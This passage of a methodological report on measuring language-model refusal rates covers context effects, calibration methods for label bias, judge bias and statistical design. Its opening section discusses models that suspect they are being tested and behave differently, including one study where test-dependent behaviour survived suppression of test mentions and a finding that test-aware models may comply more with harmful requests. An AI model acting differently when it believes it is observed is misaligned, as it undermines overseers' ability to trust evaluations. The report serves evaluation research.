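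Counting every continuation avoids that selection. By the published counts, the model refused 45.5% of the time with the sentence about abilities and 45.7% without it. For the sentence about limits, it refused 74.6% of the time with the sentence and 73.5% without it. Deleting either sentence therefore had almost no effect on refusals, but the same suspicion reappeared in about two thirds of the continuations, usually within a few sentences. The experiment can't show what would happen if the model never suspected a test.

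Even removing every mention of being tested might not stop a model from behaving differently in tests. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models trained to write code differently in tests. Some of that difference remained after they suppressed all statements about being tested.

Adding such sentences had a clearer effect. Qwen3-32B refused 48.8% of the time when Zhuang and Aranguri inserted the thought that the user might be testing its ability to follow complex instructions, and 70.7% of the time when the thought was about its ability to refuse, though that second wording is close to a suggestion to refuse. However, Jonnalagadda (2026) cites work by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff that found only limited effects from adding or removing such sentences in open reasoning models.

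Abdelnabi and Salem note in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* that a model that is aware of being tested may comply more readily with a harmful request if it thinks there are no real consequences.

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that evaluations which rely on inserted replies could lose validity if models recognise that the replies were inserted. Africa, Souly and colleagues found in an earlier post, *Prefill awareness*, that this ability was inconsistent across models, shallow, and rarely apparent in normal conversation.

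Suspicion of a test could explain a large context effect only if the context made that suspicion much more common. Even if suspicion caused the whole 27-point gap in refusal rates between replies that mention a test and those that don't, a conversation history would have to raise the share of replies that mention a test by 37 points to raise the overall refusal rate by 10 points.

### How the sizes compare

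The table lists these effects beside some of the context effects from earlier experiments. The figures come from different models and prompts. The batching figures count changed labels, and changes in opposite directions can partly cancel out in a refusal rate.

| Source of the difference | Where it was measured | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling, one reply per request | Estimate for 440 requests, based on Llama 3.1 8B | Usually under 3.5 points |
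| Batching, after manual review | Three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters | 0.16% of labels |
| Batching, automatic labels only | 15 models | 0.00% to 2.39% of labels |
| A different judge | 35,005 replies from two models | 6.6 points |
| Deleting the sentence about a test | Qwen3-32B, 44 prompts | About 0 to 1 point |
| Two scripted refusals | Eight models, 50 ambiguous questions | 17.5 points |
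| 20 ordinary tasks first | Seven models as agents | 25 points |
| Harmful demonstrations last instead of first | Gemma-4-31B | About 35 points |
| A larger request first | Claude Opus 5 | 36.5 points |

Variation from sampling and batching is too small to explain the largest context effects. Jordan's requests were borderline, which makes replies less predictable, but each arm had 600 conversations per model. Even if every reply were a coin toss, two identical arms would differ by less than about 6 points 95% of the time. The changes of +36.5 points for Opus 5 and −15.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol are well outside that range.

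The judge is harder to rule out, especially in Dai and Patel's experiments, because they used WildGuard. With 16 harmful and 48 harmless demonstrations, Gemma's measured compliance was 51.1% when the harmful ones came last and 22% to 32% in the other orders. If Gemma really complied 51.1% of the time in every order, but every compliant answer in the other orders also contained a refusal sentence, WildGuard would relabel a third of those answers as refusals at the average rate that Feng and colleagues found. That would lower measured compliance by 17 points, less than the measured drop of 19 to 29 points. Even in this extreme case, wording alone probably can't explain the order effect, but it could have made the effect look larger than it was.

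Smaller context effects are much less certain. When Simhi and colleagues tested Llama on Do-Not-Answer and held the question fixed, it refused 5 percentage points more often after a refusal than after an answer. Because they labelled replies by keyword, a slight change in the wording of the replies could produce a difference of that size.

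## Can the calibration methods for label bias correct a refusal rate?

Calibration methods are better suited to correcting a judge than a refusal rate. They estimate how much earlier text shifts a model's answers and remove that shift. Researchers developed several of them for few-shot classification. Most date from before 2025 and helped older models a good deal. Applied directly to refusals, however, they would remove the tendency that a refusal rate is supposed to measure.

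### Four ways to estimate the bias

Each method estimates how much the model favours each label regardless of the input, then removes that preference. The methods differ mainly in the inputs they use to estimate it.

Contextual calibration, which Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2021, uses an input with no content. The experimenter keeps the demonstrations, puts "N/A" where the test review would go, and records the probability of each label. For a real review x after the demonstrations C, the corrected score of label y is

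score(y) = P(y | x, C) / P(y | "N/A", C)

and the scores are then rescaled to add up to 1. In practice, Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities from "N/A", an empty string and a placeholder for a missing word.

One of their prompts contains a negative review and a positive one. An unbiased model would give "N/A" a 50% chance of being Positive, but GPT-3 gave it 61.8%. Suppose GPT-3 then gives a real review a 55% chance:

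Positive: 0.55 / 0.618 = 0.890

Negative: 0.45 / 0.382 = 1.178

corrected P(Positive) = 0.890 / (0.890 + 1.178) ≈ 0.43

The label flips from Positive to Negative. Dividing has the same effect as raising the threshold for a Positive answer from 50% to 61.8%, or subtracting 0.48 from the log-odds of Positive for every review.

"N/A" can't reveal a bias that comes from the vocabulary of the task. Domain-context calibration, from Fei and colleagues in 2023, therefore uses random words from the unlabelled test texts. The experimenter strings together as many words as an average text contains, repeats this 20 times, and averages:

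P̄(y | C) = (1/20) · Σⱼ P(y | random textⱼ, C)

The method then divides by P̄ in the same way. GPT-J gave random words from the hate-speech tweets a 0.95 probability of "hate", so after this correction it labels a tweet hateful only if it gives "hate" a probability above 0.95.

Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, dropped artificial inputs altogether. Their method averages each label's log-probability over a batch of M real test inputs and subtracts the average:

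score(y) = ln P(y | x, C) − (1/M) · Σᵢ ln P(y | xᵢ, C)

This needs no extra runs, because the model has to process the test inputs anyway. About ten unlabelled inputs were enough for it to work well.

Leave-one-out calibration, which Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, introduced, uses the demonstrations themselves. The experimenter removes one demonstration from the prompt and has the model label its text with the help of the others. (If the demonstration stayed in the prompt, the model could copy the answer.) After doing this for every demonstration, the experimenter averages the probabilities within each true label, and then across the labels:

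P̂(y) = (1/K) · Σₗ [ average of P(y | xᵢ, C without i) over demonstrations i with true label l ]

Here K is the number of labels. Averaging in two steps stops an uneven set of demonstrations from distorting the estimate. The correction then divides by P̂, just as contextual calibration divides by its estimate from the input "N/A".

### Gains on older models, and some failures

With four film reviews in the prompt, contextual calibration raised the smallest GPT-3's average accuracy from 59.1% to 79.9%. The largest GPT-3 was already at 93.6% and rose to 94.3%. Domain-context calibration raised average macro-F1 by 20% for GPT-J and 18% for GPT-3, and helped most on tasks whose vocabulary favours one label. On the three tweet tasks with eight demonstrations, domain-context calibration raised GPT-J's score from 50.8 to 64.2, while contextual calibration lowered it to 48.4.

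One reason for such failures is that "N/A" isn't neutral. Fei and colleagues found that calibrating with it biased GPT-J towards Positive on sentiment tasks. In tasks that compare two texts, both texts become "N/A", and Zhou and colleagues suspect that the model treats them as a match. On one such task, where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question, contextual calibration cut the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2-S from 81.2% to 56.9%. Batch calibration gave 82.5% on the same task and raised the model's average over 13 tasks from 66.2% to 74.4%.

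Contextual calibration also does badly on models trained to follow instructions, which are the ones whose refusals people measure. It lowered the score of an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 from 64.1 to 56.7 on the tweet tasks when the prompt included instructions. Reif and Schwartz tested ten models on 279 tasks and found that contextual calibration made label bias substantially worse in the instruction-tuned ones. They suggest this happens because placeholders and random words look too little like the inputs these models were trained on.

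Their leave-one-out method beat both contextual and domain-context calibration when the prompt had 8 or 16 demonstrations, but it left considerable bias. One of their measures of bias is

relative standard deviation = (standard deviation of accuracy across labels) / (overall accuracy)

A model that gets 90% of one label right and 50% of the other, with equal numbers of each, scores 0.20 / 0.70 ≈ 0.29. Before calibration, the Llama 2 models scored around 0.4 with eight demonstrations.

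More recent results are also mixed. *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) compares contextual and batch calibration with its own method, which subtracts average log-probabilities taken from 100 labelled questions, with equal numbers of each answer. The table shows some of the changes in accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points.

| Task and version of the model | Accuracy before | Contextual | Batch | Labelled questions |
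|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no reading questions, base | 59.0% | +11.8 | +26.5 | +28.9 |
| Yes-or-no reading questions, instruction-tuned | 86.6% | +2.8 | +2.1 | +2.1 |
| Does one sentence follow from another, base | 49.0% | +11.7 | +4.3 | +5.4 |
| Does one sentence follow from another, instruction-tuned | 53.4% | +1.2 | +2.2 | +3.7 |
| Social science multiple choice, base | 69.7% | −14.0 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
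| Social science multiple choice, instruction-tuned | 72.6% | −1.0 | +0.5 | +0.3 |

The instruction-tuned version changes much less in either direction. A current chat model may have little label bias of this kind left to correct, at least on ordinary questions.

Bhatt and Ivanova also tested whether a correction from one setting works in another. They counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the bias reduction. Transfers succeeded only 10.4% of the time between prompt formats, 10.4% between models of the same family, and 21.9% between datasets. An evaluator therefore can't estimate a correction once and reuse it across context arms.

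### Changing contexts and longer labels

The four original methods assume that every test input follows the same demonstrations. In a conversation, or in a system that picks new demonstrations for each input, the context changes every time, and the bias changes with it. In *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning*, Tan, Hou and colleagues (2025) repeated contextual calibration for each input, which requires three content-free inputs each time. Accuracy fell in 10 of 16 comparisons on two Qwen2.5 models.

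Their alternative uses the model's surprise at each demonstration's label:

surprise = −ln P(yⱼ | xⱼ, earlier demonstrations)

A label to which the model assigned 90% probability has a surprise of 0.11, and one assigned 10% has a surprise of 2.30. A small network, trained on labelled data, takes the sequence of surprises as input and outputs an adjustment for each label. These adjustments raised average accuracy by 4.6 points for the 3-billion-parameter model and 3.5 points for the 7-billion-parameter model.

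Tan and colleagues noticed that adding a demonstration tended to push predictions away from its label. This is the opposite of the recency bias in GPT-3, so evaluators should check the direction of the effect in their model before correcting for it.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, dealt with labels of different length. The probability of a label is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so long labels lose out. Their method takes the nth root for a label of n tokens, does the same for inputs with no content, and divides:

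score(y) = P(y | x, C)^(1/n) / P(y | no content, C)^(1/n)

For Llama 3.1 8B, average macro-F1 over eight datasets rose from 54.2 to 63.5. Contextual calibration without the root scored 15.4, because dividing by the very small probabilities of long labels made the model predict those labels almost regardless of the input.

A refusal is usually a sentence or more, so length would matter a great deal in calibrating refusals this way. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense advise against using the method on full sentences. A fluent sentence is already fairly probable without any input, and dividing by that probability would penalise the reply for being fluent.

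### What calibration would erase

Calibration also has practical obstacles. P(refuse) is the total probability of all the replies that a judge would label as refusals, and no one can list them all. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem in tests where the model had to extract a phrase from a text, such as the name of a film's director. They corrected only the first token, since the rest of the answer followed almost automatically. That shortcut looks unsafe for refusals because, in Dai and Patel's experiments, Llama often copied an agreeable opening phrase and then declined. Many commercial interfaces also hide token probabilities or return them for only the 20 most likely tokens.

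An evaluator could estimate refusal rates without token probabilities by sending each request 20 times and counting the refusals. The standard error for one request would be as high as 11 percentage points, but averaging over hundreds of requests would reduce it.

A harder problem would remain even with perfect probabilities. Calibration needs a target, and in few-shot classification the target is usually an even split. This makes sense for film reviews if half of them are positive. Bhatt and Ivanova state explicitly that an unbiased model should give the answers equal average scores only if the dataset contains equal numbers of each. Refusals have no such target, because we don't know how often a model should refuse "N/A", and how readily it refuses real requests is what the evaluation measures.

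Calibrating Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to an even split, both with no earlier turn and after the larger request, would turn all four of Jordan's compliance rates into roughly 50%. This would erase the difference between the models and the effect of the earlier turn.

Some suites do come with a target refusal rate. In XSTest, 200 of the 450 prompts are unsafe, so a perfect model would refuse 44% of them. If a model refuses 60%, at least 70 of its 270 refusals are over-refusals, and the evaluator needs to report them. Calibrating the model to 44% would hide the excess. Calibration does preserve how well the model separates unsafe requests from safe ones, which is useful to know but isn't a refusal rate. Gupta and Tanwisuth measured this separation as discriminability.

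### Using the cold condition as the target

Calibration makes more sense if the goal is to find out what the context added. The target is then the same model's response to the same requests with no earlier turns. In log-odds, the shift that context c causes is

shift(c) = average over i of [ log-odds of refusing xᵢ in context c − log-odds of refusing xᵢ cold ]

Batch calibration subtracts the average in context c, which leaves every model with an average of zero. The correction here then adds back the model's cold average, so each model keeps its own tendency to refuse. Models commonly refuse a given request every time or never, which makes the log-odds infinite, so the plain difference R(m, c) − R(m, cold) is often more practical.

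Subtracting the average shift from the results in context c doesn't produce a better refusal rate, because it only gives back the cold results, which the evaluator already had. The correction would save work only if a shift measured on one set of requests also held for others, and the evidence is against that. In Jordan's experiment, the larger request greatly raised Opus 5's compliance on the opinion requests but not on the borderline benchmark prompts. Correcting the benchmark result with the shift from the opinion requests would probably have made it worse.

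### Correcting a judge that learns from examples

A judge's bias toward one label is a real error, because the right label for a reply doesn't depend on the order of the examples in the judge's prompt. Evaluators who build a judge or a harm classifier by putting labelled examples in its prompt can therefore expect example order to cause errors, as it did with the film reviews.

Caselli and Plaza-del-Arco (2025), in *Learning from Disagreement*, measured the effect of example order on five collections of social media posts that people had labelled for sexism, hate speech or offensive language. Six Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, from 3 to 72 billion parameters, classified the posts after seeing ten toxic and ten non-toxic examples, either shuffled or with all the non-toxic ones first. Across the 90 pairs of scores, the order changed macro-F1 by an average of just under 3 points, but the difference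 was occasionally much bigger. On one set of offensive tweets, Llama 3 8B scored 69.0 with the non-toxic examples first and 54.6 with the examples shuffled.

Macro-F1 doesn't show which label gained, but the published scores and class sizes are enough to work out how many posts a model labelled toxic. These are two of the larger changes:

| Model and posts | Labelled toxic by people | By the model, non-toxic examples first | By the model, shuffled |
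|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, offensive tweets | 33% | 53% | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, hate speech on the site Gab | 9% | 35% | 18% |

Reordering the same 20 examples changed the measured rate of offensive tweets by 23 points. The smaller model's result fits recency bias, since the ordered prompt ends with ten toxic examples, but the larger model's result goes in the opposite direction. Across all datasets, the 3-billion-parameter Llama did better with shuffled examples in 13 of 15 comparisons, while the 8-billion-parameter model did better with ordered examples in 14 of 15.

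Caselli and Plaza-del-Arco conclude that the best order depends on model size and contrast this with Lu and colleagues, who found no order that worked across models. The two results seem compatible in that both rule out a single good order for every judge. The role of size is still uncertain, because there was only one shuffle per dataset and no version that put the toxic examples first.

The models almost never refused to classify a post, but they often failed to answer in the required format, up to 84% of the time for the largest Qwen model when given no examples. Caselli and Plaza-del-Arco counted these failures as non-toxic. In a safety evaluation, the same rule would make a tested model look more harmless whenever the judge model failed to format its answer correctly.

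Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, applied calibration to an extreme form of label bias, in which a model gives the same label to almost every input. They had five models of 8 to 9 billion parameters sort XSTest prompts into safe and unsafe. Three of the five were diffusion models, which fill in the words of a reply over several passes instead of writing from left to right. With four or more demonstrations, two of the models labelled at least 97% of the prompts unsafe, whatever order the demonstrations were in. Half of the prompts were safe, so these two models were about 50% accurate, and from accuracy alone they could be mistaken for models that were simply bad at the task.

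Guo and Yuan repeated the test with 20 pairs of label words, most of them on film reviews. With eight demonstrations, 45 of 86 combinations of model and label pair had collapsed in this way. Contextual calibration repaired 16 of them. Batch calibration brought all 45 back to a roughly even split of labels, but restored accuracy in only 36. In the other nine, the scores left after removing the preference were unrelated to the input. An even split of labels therefore doesn't prove that a judge works, and its labels still have to be compared with human ones.

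Batch calibration also assumes that replies split evenly between the labels, which real replies rarely do. Only 9% of the Gab posts were hateful, so a judge that labelled half of them hateful would be wrong about at least 41% of the posts. Batch-calibrating the judge separately in each context arm would also push every arm towards the same refusal rate, erasing the effect of context, just as calibrating the tested model does.

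Leave-one-out calibration and Bhatt and Ivanova's method avoid this because they use labelled examples and weight each label equally, however common it is in the test. For a refusal judge, the evaluator would have people label a sample of replies from every arm, and would then apply the same correction to all the arms. About 100 labelled items were generally enough in Bhatt and Ivanova's tests. Corrections transfer poorly, so the evaluator would need a new estimate after changing the judge's prompt, and probably also for a tested model whose replies read very differently.

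## How should an evaluation be designed to control for order and priming?

A model's refusal rate varies with context, so an evaluator has to decide which rate to estimate before writing any prompts. Four rates are worth considering.

| Quantity | Decision it suits |
|---|---|
| Cold rate | Tracking one model across versions, or checking a result against published single-prompt scores |
| Average over a stated set of contexts | Comparing models for general use |
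| Rate in one realistic context | Choosing a model for a particular product |
| Worst case over a set of contexts | Deciding whether a model's refusals are reliable enough for a serious risk |

The cold rate is easy to measure and reproduce, but it can be higher or lower than the rate in deployment. Llama-3.1-8B handled 5.7% of harmful agent tasks safely when cold and 57.8% after 20 ordinary tasks, while Claude Opus 5 complied with Jordan's opinion requests more than twice as often after a larger request. Someone choosing a model for a customer-service product should put that product's system prompt and typical earlier turns before the test requests, even if others can't compare their results with the outcome.

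An average refusal rate over contexts is hard to interpret unless the evaluator states the weights. Suppose model A refuses 60% of requests after an answered question and 40% after a refused one, while model B refuses 45% and 50%. With equal weights, A refuses more (50% against 47.5%). If four fifths of conversations contain an earlier refusal, B refuses more (49% against 44%). *Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) makes the more general point that pooled results need a specified distribution of test configurations. Developers can take the weights from usage logs. Outside evaluators usually have to choose them, and equal weights are fine if they report that choice.

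Worst-case figures tend to be exaggerated because the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. If ten contexts had the same true compliance rate and each estimate had a standard error of 2.5 points, the highest estimate would be about 3.8 points above the truth on average. An evaluator can avoid this by using half of the requests to find the worst context and the other half to measure its compliance rate. The worst context is the one with the highest compliance rate when requests are harmful, but the lowest when they are safe.

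The evaluator also has to decide whether the refusal rate should describe only the requests tested or all requests of that kind. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, draws this distinction for accuracy. Two models can differ significantly on a fixed benchmark without differing significantly on the wider population of similar questions. Most readers take a refusal rate to describe the wider population, so the calculations below treat the requests as a sample from it.

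There is little official guidance on refusal tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft of voluntary practices in January 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises evaluators to use averages for typical behaviour and worst-case statistics for risk assessment, but it explicitly excludes refusal testing. Much of the useful advice therefore comes from work on other kinds of evaluation.

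### The arms

Every arm should contain the same test requests, word for word, and one arm should present them without any demonstrations or priming turns. Each trial should start a new conversation, so that no reply becomes context for the next request.

A neutral arm, with harmless earlier text about as long as that in the other arms, helps separate the effect of having any earlier text from the effect of its content. Refusals are usually short, so choosing short answers for the neutral arm is better than padding the refusals with filler. Harmless text can also change refusal rates, as it did for Sun and colleagues and for Jordan, so the neutral arm can't replace the cold arm. For the same reason, two different neutral texts are better than one. If their refusal rates differ, the evaluator knows not to treat either as a baseline.

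Demonstrations shouldn't reappear among the test requests, even reworded, because a model may repeat the reply it has just seen. In a suite like SORRY-Bench, which has many versions of each base request, all versions of a request should therefore go on the same side of the split. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for tuning prompts and keeping the rest for the final result. That suits capability tests, where evaluators try to get the best performance out of a model, but a refusal test needs much less tuning. A few dozen requests may be enough for demonstrations and for checking the judge, which leaves nearly all the others for measurement.

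The evaluator has to measure the cold arm anew, even after sending the requests cold to select them. For the borderline benchmark prompts in Jordan's experiment, compliance was 42.3% during selection and 23.1% when the prompts were sent cold again. A prompt that the model refuses 90% of the time can be selected because of one compliant answer, so the selection results overstate compliance. An evaluator who reused them as a baseline would have started 19 points too high and could have attributed the drop to the earlier turn.

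Empty replies and uneven disagreement between judges can also create a false difference between arms. Hidden reasoning counts toward the token limit, and GPT-5 mini returned no visible text when Jordan set the limit below 2,048 tokens. If a longer context makes a model reason for longer, more replies will come back empty in that arm, and a judge could mistake them for refusals. In Jordan's benchmark run, the two judges disagreed on 18.3% of cold replies and 11.1% of replies in longer conversations. Dropping the disputed replies would have removed a larger share of the cold replies, so Jordan kept them all.

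### Scripted turns and own turns

Scripting the assistant's earlier turns gives every model the same history, though the script probably resembles some models' own writing more than others'. Letting each model write those turns is more realistic, but the histories then differ between models.

Using each model's own earlier replies seems better for a comparison meant to predict behaviour in use, because those replies are part of how the model behaves. Scripted turns are better for finding out why two models differ. An evaluator with the resources for both could record the histories that models A and B produce, then run each model on both sets. If A refuses more than B on either set, the difference comes from the models. If both refuse more on A's history, part of the original difference came from what A had said earlier.

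When the model generates the earlier turns itself, keeping only the trials where it responded as the experimenter wanted can bias the result. Suppose an arm is meant to test the effect of an earlier refusal, but the model sometimes answers the opening request. Dropping those trials can make the refusal appear to have an effect even if it has none.

Suppose half of the topics are sensitive for a model, and the opening turn has no effect on how the model responds to the test request.

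| Topics | Refuses the opening request | Complies with the test request |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 90% | 10% |
| Not sensitive | 30% | 70% |

Across all trials, the model complies 40% of the time, the same rate as with no earlier turns. Three quarters of the trials with a refused opening are about sensitive topics, so compliance in those trials is 0.75 · 10% + 0.25 · 70% = 25%. The evaluator would report that an earlier refusal lowers compliance by 15 points.

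Comparing each request with its own cold rate removes most of this bias, but requests whose opening the model never refused still drop out. When Jordan restricted the analysis to refused openings, only 49 of Opus 5's 60 requests remained, so a comparison with another model would no longer use the same set of requests. The restriction also changed GPT-5 mini's effect from +5.2 points to +0.6 and Gemini 3 Flash's from −2.2 to −7.1. It is therefore safer to keep every trial in the main analysis, as Jordan did and as medical trials do with patients who don't take their pills. The share of refused openings should be reported with the result, since an "after a refusal" arm in which the model refused 60% of openings is a weaker test than one in which it refused them all.

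The choice of opening turn can also be confounded with the request. For the arm with an unrelated refusal, Jordan paired each of the 60 requests with five different openings from other subjects. Opus 5's effect stayed between +14.2 and +20.0 points in all five pairings, so a few odd combinations probably didn't cause it.

### Which orders to run

Suppose a prompt has four demonstrations, A and B with refusals and C and D with answers. There are 24 possible orders. Running all of them (full permutation) balances the order completely, but with eight demonstrations there are 40,320 orders to run.

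Random orders are the simplest alternative, but they balance position only on average, and a small sample can be quite uneven. With four demonstrations and four random orders, the chance that each demonstration comes last exactly once is only about 9%.

Rotation guarantees this balance by moving the first demonstration to the end each time. A Williams design also balances how often each demonstration comes directly before each of the others.

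| | Rotation | Williams design |
|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | A B C D | A B D C |
| Order 2 | B C D A | B C A D |
| Order 3 | C D A B | C D B A |
| Order 4 | D A B C | D A C B |

In both columns, every demonstration appears once in each position. But in the rotation, B comes directly after A in three of the four orders, and A never comes directly after B. If refusal A has a special effect when refusal B follows it, that effect is present in three of the four orders. In the Williams design, each of the 12 possible ordered pairs of neighbours appears exactly once.

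A Williams design needs as many orders as there are demonstrations if that number is even, and twice as many if it is odd, so eight demonstrations need eight orders and five need ten. The evaluator should randomly assign the demonstrations to the letters in the design.

These four orders still leave out some patterns of refusals and answers that appear in the full 24. If R is a refusal and N is an answer, the Williams design above contains R R N N, R N R N, N N R R and N R N R, but not R N N R or N R R N. The two refusals come last in one of its four orders, compared with one in six under full permutation. That could matter, because Dai and Patel's results suggest that several of the most recent demonstrations act together. With four demonstrations, I would run all 24 orders if each can have enough requests, and otherwise use a Williams design. With many demonstrations, a large number of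 random orders is usually good enough.

The evaluator should assign each chosen demonstration order to a random share of the requests and use the same pairings for every model. Otherwise, one model may get its hardest requests in its most permissive order.

### Picking the best order

Developers who want the most accurate classifier can try many orders on a development set and keep the best one. Li and colleagues found that trying 16 to 32 orders was enough to reach over 98% of the best order's accuracy on classification tasks, and that about 250 development items were enough. If the developer then deploys the model with the chosen order, the accuracy with that order is the right one to report.

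No demonstration order is the "best" one for measuring a refusal rate, so choosing the order with the most refusals on harmful requests amounts to choosing the result. If refusal rates vary between orders with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest of ten orders will on average be 7.7 points above the mean. A developer could publish that higher figure using only real replies.

*On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) reports that the top-ranked prompt frequently changes between evaluation conditions, especially with small budgets. *MEQA* (2025), a scheme for grading benchmarks, gives its lowest mark on this point to benchmarks that report only the best-performing prompt, and its highest to those that also report measures such as the average over prompts. For refusals, the useful figures are the average and the spread over orders. Searching for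 an extreme order makes sense only when the goal is to measure the worst case, and the final figure should then come from requests that were not used in the search.

### The error that more requests can't remove

The standard error of a refusal rate R, measured with one reply to each of N independent requests, is

SE = √( R · (1 − R) / N )

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error beside every score. For 400 requests and a refusal rate of 50%, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval extends about 4.9 points either way.

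This formula covers the choice of requests and the randomness of the replies. It leaves out the choice of order. If the refusal rate varies between orders with a standard deviation of σ, and the evaluator divides the requests evenly among V random orders, then approximately

total SE = √( R · (1 − R) / N + σ² / V )

With σ = 5 points and a single order for all 400 requests, the total standard error is √(2.5² + 5²) ≈ 5.6 points. Adding requests shrinks only the first term, so the total cannot fall below 5. Spreading ten orders over the same 400 requests reduces it to √(2.5² + 5²/10) ≈ 3.0 points without requiring more replies.

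The last column of this table shows how often an ordinary 95% interval, calculated without the order term, would contain the true average over all orders.

| Design | Total standard error | Ordinary 95% interval is right |
|---|---|---|
| 400 requests, one order | 5.6 points | 62% of the time |
| 4,000 requests, one order | 5.1 points | 24% |
| 400 requests, ten orders | 3.0 points | 90% |
| 400 requests, a new random order for each | 2.5 points | 95% |

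If a test uses only one arbitrary order, making it larger gives a more misleading confidence interval, because the interval shrinks around the rate for that order. In simulations with prompts, judges and temperatures, Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, also found that ordinary intervals contained the true value less often as the number of items grew.

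The last row is often the right choice, but reusing a limited set of orders may cost less, because providers may charge less for the beginning of a prompt that they have already processed. It also makes it easier for a person to read every context before it is sent. Sending many requests with each order also shows how much the refusal rate varies between orders. Ten or twenty orders seem a reasonable compromise.

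The 5 points are an assumption. Li and colleagues measured about 2 points for accuracy, and nobody has measured σ for refusals over random orders. If σ is 2, the total error would be 3.2 points with one order and 2.6 with ten, a modest improvement. The evaluator can run a small pilot to estimate which value applies. The choice of demonstrations adds error in the same way, and running the same four demonstrations in all 24 orders does not reduce it. For a result that holds for demonstrations of that kind in general, the evaluator needs several sets of demonstrations as well as several orders.

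A pilot can also show whether testing several orders is worth the money. Messing had three judge models rate 141 replies to prompts from a safety benchmark. Differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and their disagreements over particular replies for another 16.7%. The wording of the judges' prompts accounted for less than 0.5%, but because the replies were fixed, the study did not measure the effect of context given to the tested models. Messing projected that going from one judge and one prompt to three of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

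### Are repeats worth it?

Sending a request several times reduces the error from random variation in the replies, but not the error from the choice of requests. In Miller's example, the chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. Collecting two replies per question instead of one reduces the variance by a third, collecting four reduces it by half, and no number of repeats can reduce it by more than two thirds. Refusals are usually more consistent than that, so repeats help less. If a model always refuses half of the requests and never refuses the other half, repeats don't help at all.

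Jordan's borderline requests are a favourable case for repeats, but adding requests still reduced the margin of error more than repeating them did. For Opus 5, increasing the number of replies to each of the 60 requests from one to ten narrowed the margin of error on the larger-request effect from 12.9 points to 8.6. Increasing the number of requests from 10 to 60, with ten replies to each, narrowed it from 19.4 points to 8.7.

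Larsen recommends at least three replies per prompt, which is sensible for labelling individual requests but less important for an overall rate. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes how to choose the number from data by running 100 items ten times each and adding repeats only until the remaining random variance is small compared with the variance between items. If an evaluator does use repeats, each should have a different order, since this reduces both kinds of error without adding runs.

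Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute. Miller advises against it because it changes the behaviour under study. If a model's first word determines whether it refuses, and it refuses a request 60% of the time at its normal temperature, it will refuse that request every time at temperature 0.

### Comparing two arms

Because both arms contain the same requests, the evaluator can compare them one request at a time. Let yᵢ be 1 if the model refused request i and 0 if it didn't. The effect of context c is the average of the differences

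dᵢ = yᵢ(context c) − yᵢ(cold)

and its standard error is the standard deviation of the dᵢ divided by √N.

For example, a model refuses 200 of 400 requests without a priming turn and 240 with one. Sixty requests changed to refusal and 20 changed away from it, so the effect is +10 points. Treating the two conditions as unrelated samples gives a standard error of 3.5 points, while the paired calculation gives √((0.20 − 0.10²) / 400) ≈ 2.2 points. The paired calculation needs no additional data if the evaluator has kept the results for individual requests.

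Pairing can help even more in other kinds of evaluation. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) considers a coding test with 164 problems. For the difference between two typical models to be significant, it has to be about 11 points in an unpaired comparison, 8 in a paired one, and 2 to 4 if the paired comparison also averages many replies. Much of the gain from averaging depends on replies being more random than they usually are in refusal tests.

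When an evaluation repeats or rewords requests, the evaluator should resample whole requests. They draw N requests at random with replacement, keep all the replies to each one in every arm, recalculate the effect, and repeat this some 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions because paraphrases of one question aren't independent. Ignoring such groups can seriously understate the uncertainty. In one reading test where many questions share a passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the ordinary one.

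If all the requests shared one order, resampling them doesn't account for the effect of order. The evaluator then has to resample the orders too, or fit a mixed model, which is a regression with separate random terms for requests and orders.

Running the cold arm twice is also a useful check on the evaluation itself. The two runs should agree within their margin of error, and if they don't, something other than context is changing the results. Jordan measured the cold rates twice, and none of the nine models' rates changed by more than 2.1 points between runs.

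### Testing whether context changes the gap

A priming turn that has a significant effect on model A but not on model B doesn't show that the models respond differently, though evaluators often report it as if it did. Suppose A's refusal rate rises by 10 points and B's by 4, each with a standard error of 4. Only A's rise is significant, but the difference between the two rises is 6 points with a standard error of about 5.7, which could easily be chance.

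The right test is for an interaction between model and context. For each request, subtract B's difference from A's:

gᵢ = dᵢ(A) − dᵢ(B)

The average of the gᵢ is the change in the gap between the models, and resampling by request gives its interval. With more than two models, a regression with a term for every combination of model and arm can test all the differences at once. For Jordan's warm-up question, this test gave a chi-squared value of 77.2 with 8 degrees of freedom, so the nine effects clearly differed in size, though all were negative. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes related methods for comparing several models on the same items.

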